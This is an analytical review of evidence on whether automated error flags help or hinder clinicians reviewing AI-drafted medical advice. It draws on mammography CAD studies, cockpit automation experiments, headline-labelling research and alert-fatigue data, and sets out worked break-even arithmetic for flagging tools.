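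In the trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Nobody in this trial rewarded clinicians for acting on alerts or pressed them to do so, as Penda had in the earlier study. If the panel was right, the main failure was disuse, and the tool might have helped patients more if clinicians had trusted it more.

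All of this bears only indirectly on the review of AI advice, because AI Consult checks the clinician's own decisions. Njeri had already examined the infant when the tool responded, so a green tick could not have replaced her examination. A doctor approving an AI's draft may see the flag before she has done any work of her own, so she could skip much more. But a red alert at Penda marks the clinician's own decision as wrong, perhaps after she has explained the plan to the patient. A doctor may find it easier to accept that a machine's draft is wrong, in which case flags on drafts would meet less resistance than Penda's did.

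### Specific flags and general warnings

Most chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but that may not be enough to make a flagging tool unnecessary. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, students chose between two possible diagnoses, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent warning. Those students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

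These students were hard to sway. People in earlier advice-taking experiments moved about 30% of the way towards an adviser's opinion on average, twice as far as these students did. A warning can have little effect on someone who already ignores the advice, so the result may not hold for doctors who trust their AI drafts. Kıyak and colleagues also made every case fit both diagnoses, so the experiment could measure how much students deferred to ChatGPT but not how well they could tell its good advice from its bad.

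Blanchard and colleagues, whose review tabulates 18 studies, report that other research supports the same conclusion. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. More specific information appeared to work better. When Cabrera and colleagues told users what kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong, the users became better at finding its errors in all three areas tested.

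Spatharioti and colleagues had participants research which car to buy using a language model that sometimes gave wrong information. Coloured highlighting showed which parts of an answer the model was less confident about. Like someone reviewing a draft, a shopper who sees a doubtful figure can look it up. Blanchard and colleagues count this kind of highlighting among the cues that change behaviour, though they consider it harder for an organisation to deploy than a standing notice.

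Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted cues promising but limited. Few of the 18 studies involved professionals, and only six measured whether people checked the answer rather than just whether they acted on it less.

### Better judgement or only more caution

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the most serious evidence against the case for flags. In the study, 400 people were given two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. They answered alone, received advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with highlighting on words that had high model uncertainty, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

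The changes made people rely less on both bad and good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect of the three. A citation can instead make people rely more on both good and bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a supporting source raised physicians' adoption of correct recommendations from 34% to 77% and cut their resistance to incorrect ones from 92% to 35%.

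Researchers can easily mistake such a shift for better review. The invented figures below compare reviewers who have no flag with two groups who catch more errors. The first group catches more only because it has become more suspicious of every draft, and the second because it has become better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

| | No flag | More cautious | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
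| **Experiment: 50 unsafe drafts, 50 sound** | | | |
| Unsafe drafts corrected | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Sound drafts needlessly changed | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 65 | 69 | 75 |
| **Clinic: 10 unsafe drafts, 90 sound** | | | |
| Unsafe drafts corrected | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Sound drafts needlessly changed | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 85 | 76 | 87 |

The two groups look identical if the researchers count only unsafe drafts. Caution also raises the overall score in the experiment, because half the drafts are unsafe. The same reviewers would make fewer right decisions in the clinic, where most drafts are sound. Half the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were flawed too, so its 7.6-point difference could in principle come from caution alone. Separate scores for the sound and flawed cases would do much to rule that out.

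Defenders of flags can reply that clinics sometimes need more caution. In the table, the cautious reviewers in the clinic catch two more unsafe drafts but also make 11 more needless changes. Many clinics would accept that if the errors caught were as serious as the missed ketoacidosis in the MedStar simulation. But a clinic that only wants more caution could try asking its reviewers to be more cautious before paying for a flagging tool.

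A better reply is that the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment was a poor flag. It marked words that the model had generated with high uncertainty, but that uncertainty can be about phrasing, and a model can generate a false statement with little uncertainty. Bo and colleagues warn that readers may misunderstand such marks. A separate tool that looks up the patient's medication list can supply information missing from both the draft and the doctor's first impression. If the doctor uses that information well, she must get better at telling safe advice from unsafe advice.

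The field results fit this reply better than they fit a general rise in caution. Clinicians who had only become more nervous would probably order more needless tests and drugs. Korom and colleagues found no type of error that was more common with AI Consult than without it, and in the later trial spending on antibiotics fell slightly. In Cırıl and colleagues' study, the extra scans doctors ordered were also mainly for patients who needed them, although the tool in that study was never wrong.

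To prevent cheating, Bo and colleagues also chose tasks that participants could not solve by looking something up. Someone who doubts the AI's estimate of the number of jellybeans in a photograph can only guess again, but the doctor who sees a red light beside the warfarin reply can check the warning within seconds by opening the medication list. Most of the promised benefit of a flag comes from that check, which the experiment did not allow. This argument holds only if the doctor does open the list, and sometimes opens it even when the light is green.

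## The case that flags make reviewers less careful

Critics of flags doubt that a doctor will keep checking the medication list when the tool raises no flag. They argue that if the tool usually finds the problem, the doctor learns to treat unflagged drafts as safe and searches them less thoroughly. The tool still misses some errors, and she now reads the drafts containing them less carefully than she would have without it. A more accurate tool misses fewer errors, but it also gives her less reason to look for them.

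Some relaxation is reasonable, so the dispute is over how much reviewers relax and how many more errors they miss as a result. Much of the experimental evidence predates language models and comes from aviation, breast screening and online news.

### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. For half the students, an automated monitor announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always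 right.

Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Students without it missed 0.18 (3%), although both groups had the same gauges and map. Aviation Today (2000) thought the gap should cause alarm about the design of modern cockpits. But the students with the monitor did better overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the monitor | Correct responses without it | Difference |
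|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 where it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

It took about three correct announcements to make up for each event the monitor missed. The monitor was worth having only because it was right far more often than it was wrong.

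The students relied on the monitor even though they tended to underestimate it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events. If doctors behave the same way, telling them how many errors a flagging tool misses may not restore their attention.

Skitka also tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. But teaching, a second crew member and an on-screen reminder to verify all failed to reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The reminder appeared only beside an instruction, so nothing on the screen prompted anyone to check when the monitor failed to announce an event.

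These students had a demanding second task, and without the monitor they caught nearly everything. Doctors reviewing AI drafts catch far less to begin with. In the MedStar simulation, which had no flags, at least 65% of doctors missed each dangerous error. A green light can only make reviewers miss errors they would otherwise have caught, so the doctors' detection rate has less room to fall than the students' did.

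### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening is closer to reviewing AI drafts, because readers go through many normal cases to find a few dangerous ones. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested how readers respond when software misses a cancer. CAD software marks areas of a mammogram that may be suspicious. Twenty British readers used it while deciding which of 60 women to recall for further tests.

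Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. It marked 10 of the 30 in the right place, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left nine unmarked. Nineteen other readers then judged the same mammograms without the software.

| Software's output on the cancer | Recall rate with the software | Recall rate without it |
|---|---|---|
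| Mark in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Excluding those six, the recall rate for unmarked cancers is 33% with the software and 54% without it.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing how badly the first had done. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, which the marks should have made easier. That difference may be due to chance, but the first group may also have been less skilled or less willing to recall patients. If so, the missing marks do not explain the whole 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

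Signal detection theory gives a rough way to tell whether readers searched less or only wanted stronger evidence before acting. Among healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, readers recalled 6% with the software and 12% without it. Combined with the recall rates for unmarked cancers, this gives a discrimination (d′) of about 0.75 with the software and 1.07 without it. If readers had only become more reluctant to recall, d′ would have stayed at 1.07 and they would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers, rather than the 21% they did recall. Reluctance would therefore account for about 14 points of the 25-point gap in recall of unmarked cancers, and poorer discrimination, perhaps from a less complete search, for the other 11. This split is very uncertain because there were only nine unmarked cancers.

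The readers' trust may have been reasonable for the software they knew. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and nobody warned them. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. A clinic could create the same problem by switching to a new adviser whose errors its flagging tool is worse at detecting.

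In a later eye-tracking study, which Sánchez summarises, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study is small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, but its result is harder to attribute to differences in skill because the same readers worked with and without the prompts.

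### What people infer from a missing label

Labels on some items can also change how people judge the rest. In the first experiment of *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) had 5,271 people rate 12 true and 12 false political headlines. Half the participants saw a warning on six of the false ones. The warning reduced the share of people who believed a false headline carrying it from 22.0% to 18.7%. But belief in false headlines without a warning rose to 22.9%, and belief in true ones rose from 53.0% to 54.2%.

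These effects are tiny, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook. In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw the headlines unmarked, a second saw "FALSE" stamped in red across 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
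|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of people thought someone had checked the unstamped headlines and found them true. That fell to 16% when true headlines had stamps too, because a missing stamp now meant nobody had checked. A flagging tool could likewise show different signs for "checked, nothing found" and "not checked".

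Trusting the unstamped headlines more was reasonable. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The same inference also made the four unstamped false headlines more credible. Pennycook and colleagues also show mathematically that anyone who updates their beliefs consistently should find a headline somewhat more credible when a fact-checker could have marked it false and did not.

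The stamps therefore do more good than harm only if they appear on enough false headlines. In the second experiment, stamps reduced willingness to share the false headlines that carried them by 13.7 percentage points, but raised willingness to share unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. The two effects cancel out when about 32% of false headlines have stamps. Pennycook and colleagues likewise estimate that warnings backfire if fewer than a third of false headlines have them, though the threshold for doctors and AI drafts could be quite different.

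Adding a "TRUE" stamp removes the ambiguity, but a checker can apply that stamp to something false. Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found in three experiments with 1,313 people that readers relied on warning labels on news even when the labels were misplaced. They attribute this to a sensible habit of trusting labels, since most labels people see are correct.

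In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

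The AI's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed shrank by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by humans widened that gap by 18 points. When the AI called true headlines false, belief in them clearly fell, by about 13 points.

Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by nine points. Some readers may have assumed that ChatGPT would have said so if a headline were false, and 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were indeed true. Two headlines are little evidence, and ChatGPT 3.5 was far weaker than current models. Still, the result suggests that some reviewers may take anything short of a red light as reassurance, even when designers expect an orange light or a message of uncertainty to put them on guard.

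### Computer-aided detection in everyday screening

Laboratory studies can exaggerate these effects by including too many errors, and they rarely last long enough for people to adapt. CAD in mammography offers a much longer test. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, later paid extra for the use of CAD.

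Early results were promising. The system Alberdi and colleagues tested marked around 90% of cancers in one evaluation, though it also placed about two marks per case on average. In a study Freer and Ulissey published in 2001, radiologists read 12,860 screening mammograms first without the marks and then with them. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, a 19.5% increase.

That design could not detect whether the software made radiologists less careful. They knew during the first reading that the software's marks would follow. If this made them search less thoroughly, the study would have credited the software with finding cancers that they would otherwise have found themselves.

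Larger studies compared screening with and without CAD. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which had adopted CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly did not recall fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance. Screening became worse overall, but mainly because of false alarms, so the study offers little support for the idea that radiologists had stopped looking.

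Lehman, Wellman and colleagues' *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) supports that idea better. It covers about 626,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Computer-aided detection (CAD) had been in use for years, but the radiologists did no better with it. They detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be chance. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower when they used it. The confidence interval was wide, from 3% to 71% lower, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned.

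An average effect of zero can also hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the earlier British trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD. The original analysis found no significant effect, but the reanalysis found that CAD helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases and hindered those who were better at it. An expert reviewer may therefore lose more from a flag than a novice, because she would otherwise catch more of the errors the tool misses.

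### Why AI screening has done better

Newer AI systems have a much better record than CAD. The most important test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

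About 90% of examinations in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The reading workload fell by 44%, yet screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI.

Finding more cancers does not rule out the critics' argument, because the AI could have added many easy cancers while relaxed readers missed some dangerous ones. Doctors would later diagnose those between screenings, as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduces them. The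 AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. This is strong evidence against the claim that automated checks make human reviewers worse overall.

MASAI is weaker evidence about what a radiologist does after a low score, because it compared two whole ways of organising screening and no group read low-scoring examinations without seeing the score. Single readers may well have become less careful with those examinations while the AI's help elsewhere more than made up for it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* indicates where such a loss would occur. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under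 MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have scored below 10 and gone to a single reader.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) has direct data on what happens after AI gives a clean result. The German study covers 461,818 women, and some of its authors work for Vara, the company that makes the AI. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist judged as normal an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists who used it found 17.6% more cancers than those who did not, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

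Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal examinations are easier to read, which would account for some of the difference. The study could not time radiologists working without the AI, so it cannot show how much the tag itself sped them up.

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists in the control group, who could not see the tag, found cancer in 25 of 107,164 such examinations. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. But radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, often after seeing the tag, and this could explain some or all of the shortfall. The software's alerts led to 204 diagnoses.

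Even a complete loss of attention would have made little difference here. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. Across both groups, radiologists found only one cancer for about every 5,800 examinations that the software classified as normal. This rate leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, but it suggests that a careful reader would have found very little.

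Accuracy is thus probably the main reason these programmes did better than CAD. CAD marked so much healthy tissue that readers had to dismiss most of its marks, and it still missed many cancers. Triage also helped, because MASAI deliberately reduced attention to low-risk examinations and kept the second reader for those most likely to show cancer. With CAD, any loss of attention was an unplanned side effect, and nobody directed the time saved to the riskier cases.

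Double reading is another safeguard. Two radiologists read every examination in the German study, and for more than half the women in the AI group, only one of them used the AI. The other never saw the AI's tags, so they could not make her less careful. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that went further by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists during their own readings. But a second reader is not essential. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 13.8% higher with AI support in the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

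The screening results limit the critics' argument more than they refute it. Relaxing after a clean result does little harm when the tool misses almost nothing that the reviewer would have caught. Tools that check AI drafts have not reached that standard. Chen and colleagues' checker for patient messages missed 42% of the errors a physician had labelled. A doctor who relied on its clean results, as the German radiologists could rely on a "normal" tag, would let many errors through.

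### The missing measurement for AI drafts

The main gap in the evidence on flags is how many errors reviewers catch, with and without the flagging tool, in AI drafts that the tool has wrongly passed. The overall result of the traffic-light trial does not show this, and neither do the AI Consult studies or the X-ray experiment by Cırıl and colleagues. A doctor could do well in all three settings and still overlook the warfarin whenever the light was green.

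An experiment to fill this gap would first have to let reviewers use the tool, performing as it would in a clinic, for long enough to form habits. It would then show them dangerous drafts with green lights, and show the same drafts without lights to a randomly chosen comparison group. Suppose reviewers catch 35% of these errors without a light and 20% with a green one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 140 readings of these drafts in each group, and more if each reviewer contributed several. The traffic-light trial had 72 physicians and three flawed recommendations. Even if one of the three had wrongly received a green light for everyone, the trial would have produced only about 36 such readings.

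## When a flag helps on balance: accuracy, false alarms and shared blind spots

Until researchers measure how reviewers handle unsafe drafts that a flagging tool has passed, arithmetic can show how many of those drafts a reviewer must still catch for the tool to be worth using.

### The break-even condition

Let q0 be the reviewer's catch rate without the tool, and s the tool's sensitivity. Once she has the tool, let qF be the share of flagged unsafe drafts that she corrects, and qC the share she corrects among unsafe drafts with a clean result. The tool raises the total number she catches only if

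s × qF + (1 − s) × qC > q0

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are unsafe and a doctor working alone catches half of them. With the tool, she corrects 90% of the unsafe drafts it flags and 20% of those it misses. All figures in this worked example are illustrative.

| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts flagged | 35 | 20 |
| Caught among those (90%) | 31.5 | 18 |
| Unsafe drafts with a clean result | 15 | 30 |
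| Caught among those (20%) | 3 | 6 |
| Total caught with the tool | 34.5 | 24 |
| Total caught without it | 25 | 25 |

The doctor behaves the same way in both columns, but the first tool helps her and the second does slight harm. A tool neither helps nor harms when s equals (q0 − qC) / (qF − qC), which is 43% here.

The threshold depends heavily on how much she relaxes when a draft isn't flagged. If she reads unflagged drafts as carefully as before, any tool that helps with flagged drafts helps overall. If she stops reading them, the tool needs a sensitivity of at least 56%. The threshold also rises with her own skill. A doctor who catches 70% of unsafe drafts alone needs a tool with a sensitivity of 71%, while one who catches 35%, about the best result for any error in the MedStar simulation, needs only 21%. A better doctor would probably do better with the tool too, which would narrow the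 difference. The pattern still fits the finding by Povyakalo and colleagues that computer-aided detection helped weaker readers of mammograms and hindered stronger ones.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. With the 70% tool, the doctor misses 14 fewer of the errors it can detect (3.5 instead of 17.5) but 4.5 more of the errors it can't (12 instead of 7.5). The tool therefore increases total harm if an error it can't detect does more than about 3.1 times as much damage as one it can (14 divided by 4.5).

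This calculation assumes that she would catch half of each kind on her own. If she would also have missed most of the errors the tool misses, relaxing does less harm. But a ratio above three is plausible. A tool that compares a draft's statements with the patient's record may find a wrong date but overlook a missing instruction to go to hospital. Missing recommendations made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

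### How much relaxing is reasonable

A doctor who reads unflagged drafts less closely may be using her time well. Suppose the tool that catches 70% of unsafe drafts also flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them unsafe, it flags 35 unsafe drafts and 95 safe ones, so its precision is 27%. Of the 870 drafts it doesn't flag, 15 are unsafe. A clean result therefore lowers the risk that a draft is unsafe from 5% to 1.7%.

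If a careful check always finds the error, the doctor would find one error in every 20 checks without the tool, and one in every 58 checks of drafts with a clean result. Checking is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than doing the checks needed to find it. If missing an error is as bad as doing 50 checks, she should check every draft when she has no tool, but skip those with a clean result when she has one. If it is as bad as doing 100 checks, she should check every draft even with the tool. Careful checks miss some errors, though. If they find only half, she would need 116 checks to find one error among drafts with a clean result, so she should skip those drafts even if missing an error is as bad as doing 100 checks.

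By this arithmetic, the doctor who skips unflagged drafts reads 130 drafts instead of 1,000 and catches 31.5 unsafe ones, more than the 25 she caught when she read everything. However, if a check takes a minute, 58 checks take about an hour, and a serious bleed is far worse for a patient and a hospital than the loss of an hour of a doctor's time. A clinic could reasonably let doctors skim unflagged replies about appointments but expect them to read unflagged replies about medicines.

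How much the doctor should relax also depends on the tool's sensitivity. With the 40% tool, 30 of 885 clean results would be unsafe, or about one in 30. Skipping the checks on them would then be a mistake even if a missed error were only as bad as 50 extra checks. The doctor can hardly learn from experience which tool she has, because she sees false alarms every day but rarely hears about an error that both she and the tool missed.

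### A detailed audit of one tool

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports unusually complete figures on an automated flagging tool. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The researchers checked all 606 of the tool's flags by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the ones they judged correct.

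| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Flags |
|---|---|
| A real error | 284 |
| A correct claim that the tool misjudged | 235 |
| A claim that another source supported | 50 |
| A claim based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

A doctor might be glad of some flags in the last group, since an outdated threshold can matter to a patient.

A single run of the tool caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the internist had confirmed, and three runs combined caught between 71% and 80%. These figures are close to those in the two columns of the worked example. A reviewer who behaved like the doctor in that example would do slightly worse with one run of this tool and clearly better with three. Each extra run costs a few cents per question, but three runs also produce more false flags than one. The tool's true sensitivity is probably lower than these figures, because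 all 59 errors come from questions where it had flagged something at least once.

A flag was more likely to be correct when several checks agreed. The tool searched the guidelines in four ways. A flagged claim was a real error 26% of the time when only one search led to a flag, and 56% of the time when all four did. A second, stronger model also rechecked every flag. Showing doctors only the flags it confirmed would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but hidden 50 of the 284 flags on real errors. The second model also agreed with 113 of the 235 flags that were the first model's mistakes, so many false alarms would have remained.

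The internist also reviewed 100 claims that the tool had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From her results, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This rate is per claim. If errors are independent, about one in five answers with seven accepted claims would contain at least one unflagged error. The tool accepted 14,274 claims, so it probably missed about 450 errors, compared with the 284 it flagged. This gives a sensitivity of about 39%, in line with the single-run figure, although the confidence interval implies a range of 23% to 75%.

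All five errors that the internist found among the accepted claims were small changes, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. A simple comparison of numbers and wording would have caught four of them. Three of the 11 accepted claims that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. A clinic could show doctors these disputes as a third result, between flagged and clean, and ask them not to relax their checking of those drafts.

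False alarms can also damage good answers. The system rewrote the claims it had flagged, and 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in its final answers came from its own corrections. A doctor who edits a correct draft because of a false alarm could also introduce an error.

### Detection benchmarks

Broader tests suggest finding errors is hard for many models. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, asked 14 models to say whether a passage contained a false statement. Half the passages did, so guessing would score about 50%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored around 84%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Models were worse at marking the false words and supplying the right ones. They also had trouble with records of AI agents planning and using software tools, where the best scores were 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. Developers have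 since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

Even a tool that scores 84% would raise many false alarms in a clinic where most drafts are safe. If it were right about 84% of unsafe drafts and 84% of safe ones, it would flag 42 of the 50 unsafe drafts in the worked example and 152 of the 950 safe ones, giving a precision of 22%.

A detector's benchmark score may not predict how well it works in a clinic. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare how researchers test such detectors. Some tests use errors that a model made naturally, while others use errors that researchers planted, as Qiu and colleagues did. Tests also differ in whether a detector must judge a whole answer, a claim or a few words. In one of their examples, the same marked passage can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on how finely the human annotators marked the error and how the test measures overlap.

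Overall accuracy can also hide the share of unsafe drafts that a tool misses, which is the number a clinic most needs. If 5% of drafts are unsafe, a tool that never flags anything is 95% accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checking model accepts the actual errors of the model it checks. This rate is 1 − s in the break-even condition.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

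A developer can usually raise a tool's sensitivity by having it flag more drafts, but most of the extra flags will be false. Reviewers who see too many false flags may stop acting on the true ones. This alert fatigue lowers qF in the break-even condition. The 70% tool in the worked example stops helping if the doctor corrects fewer than 63% of the unsafe drafts it flags. If false alarms reduce that share to 60%, she catches 24 unsafe drafts, the same number as with the 40% tool whose flags she takes seriously.

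Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Such rates are the usual evidence of alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

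But a high override rate may also mean that the alerts are poor and the doctors are right. A perfect reviewer would override 73% of the flags from a tool with 27% precision. In the 23 studies, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88%. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Some alerts were false because the software compared prescriptions too far apart in time, or did not use patient data such as a heart tracing.

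These doctors seem to have judged reasonably, though pharmacists may also hesitate to challenge a prescriber. An override rate cannot distinguish good judgement from fatigue, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also argues. To detect fatigue, a hospital would have to track whether the share of correct alerts that doctors act on falls over time.

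The design of an alert affects how often doctors act on it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged in 2024 at a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. The software used three levels of alert:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
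|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The last figure was bound to be high, because the software blocked prescriptions that doctors did not revise. The hospital also used different alert levels for different problems, so asking for a reason does not explain the whole gap between 1% and 54%. Still, the alerts that doctors could ignore without a click evidently achieved very little. If AI drafts came with a coloured light that was as easy to ignore, qF might be closer to the bottom of this range than to the 90% in the worked example.

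A stronger alert makes doctors act on more flags, both true and false. Tang and colleagues used the software's rules as the standard, so their study does not show how many of the stopped prescriptions were actually wrong.

One episode at the hospital suggests that more alerts do not always reduce doctors' attention, at least when the alerts are specific and easy to act on. In April 2024, pharmacists corrected the dose rule for a nasal spray for children. Flags on the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year doctors did not go ahead with 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. The share of all flagged prescriptions that they stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. By December it had fallen to 33%, about where the earlier upward trend would have led without the change.

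There is little evidence that such software helps patients, although it has long been in use. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review covering 1990 to the end of 2024, found only eight studies that met its criteria and calls the effect on patients unproven. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review of AI tools, the successful ones tended to prompt a single action that a clinician could take immediately. Fewer than 5% of the records in that review reported verified measurements of how a tool changed the way people worked.

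More accurate AI alerts could replace alert fatigue with overreliance. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study of junior doctors in Australia, suggests that busy doctors may accept precise alerts automatically, just as they now dismiss imprecise ones. None of the doctors appears to have used AI-based alerts, so this is a prediction.

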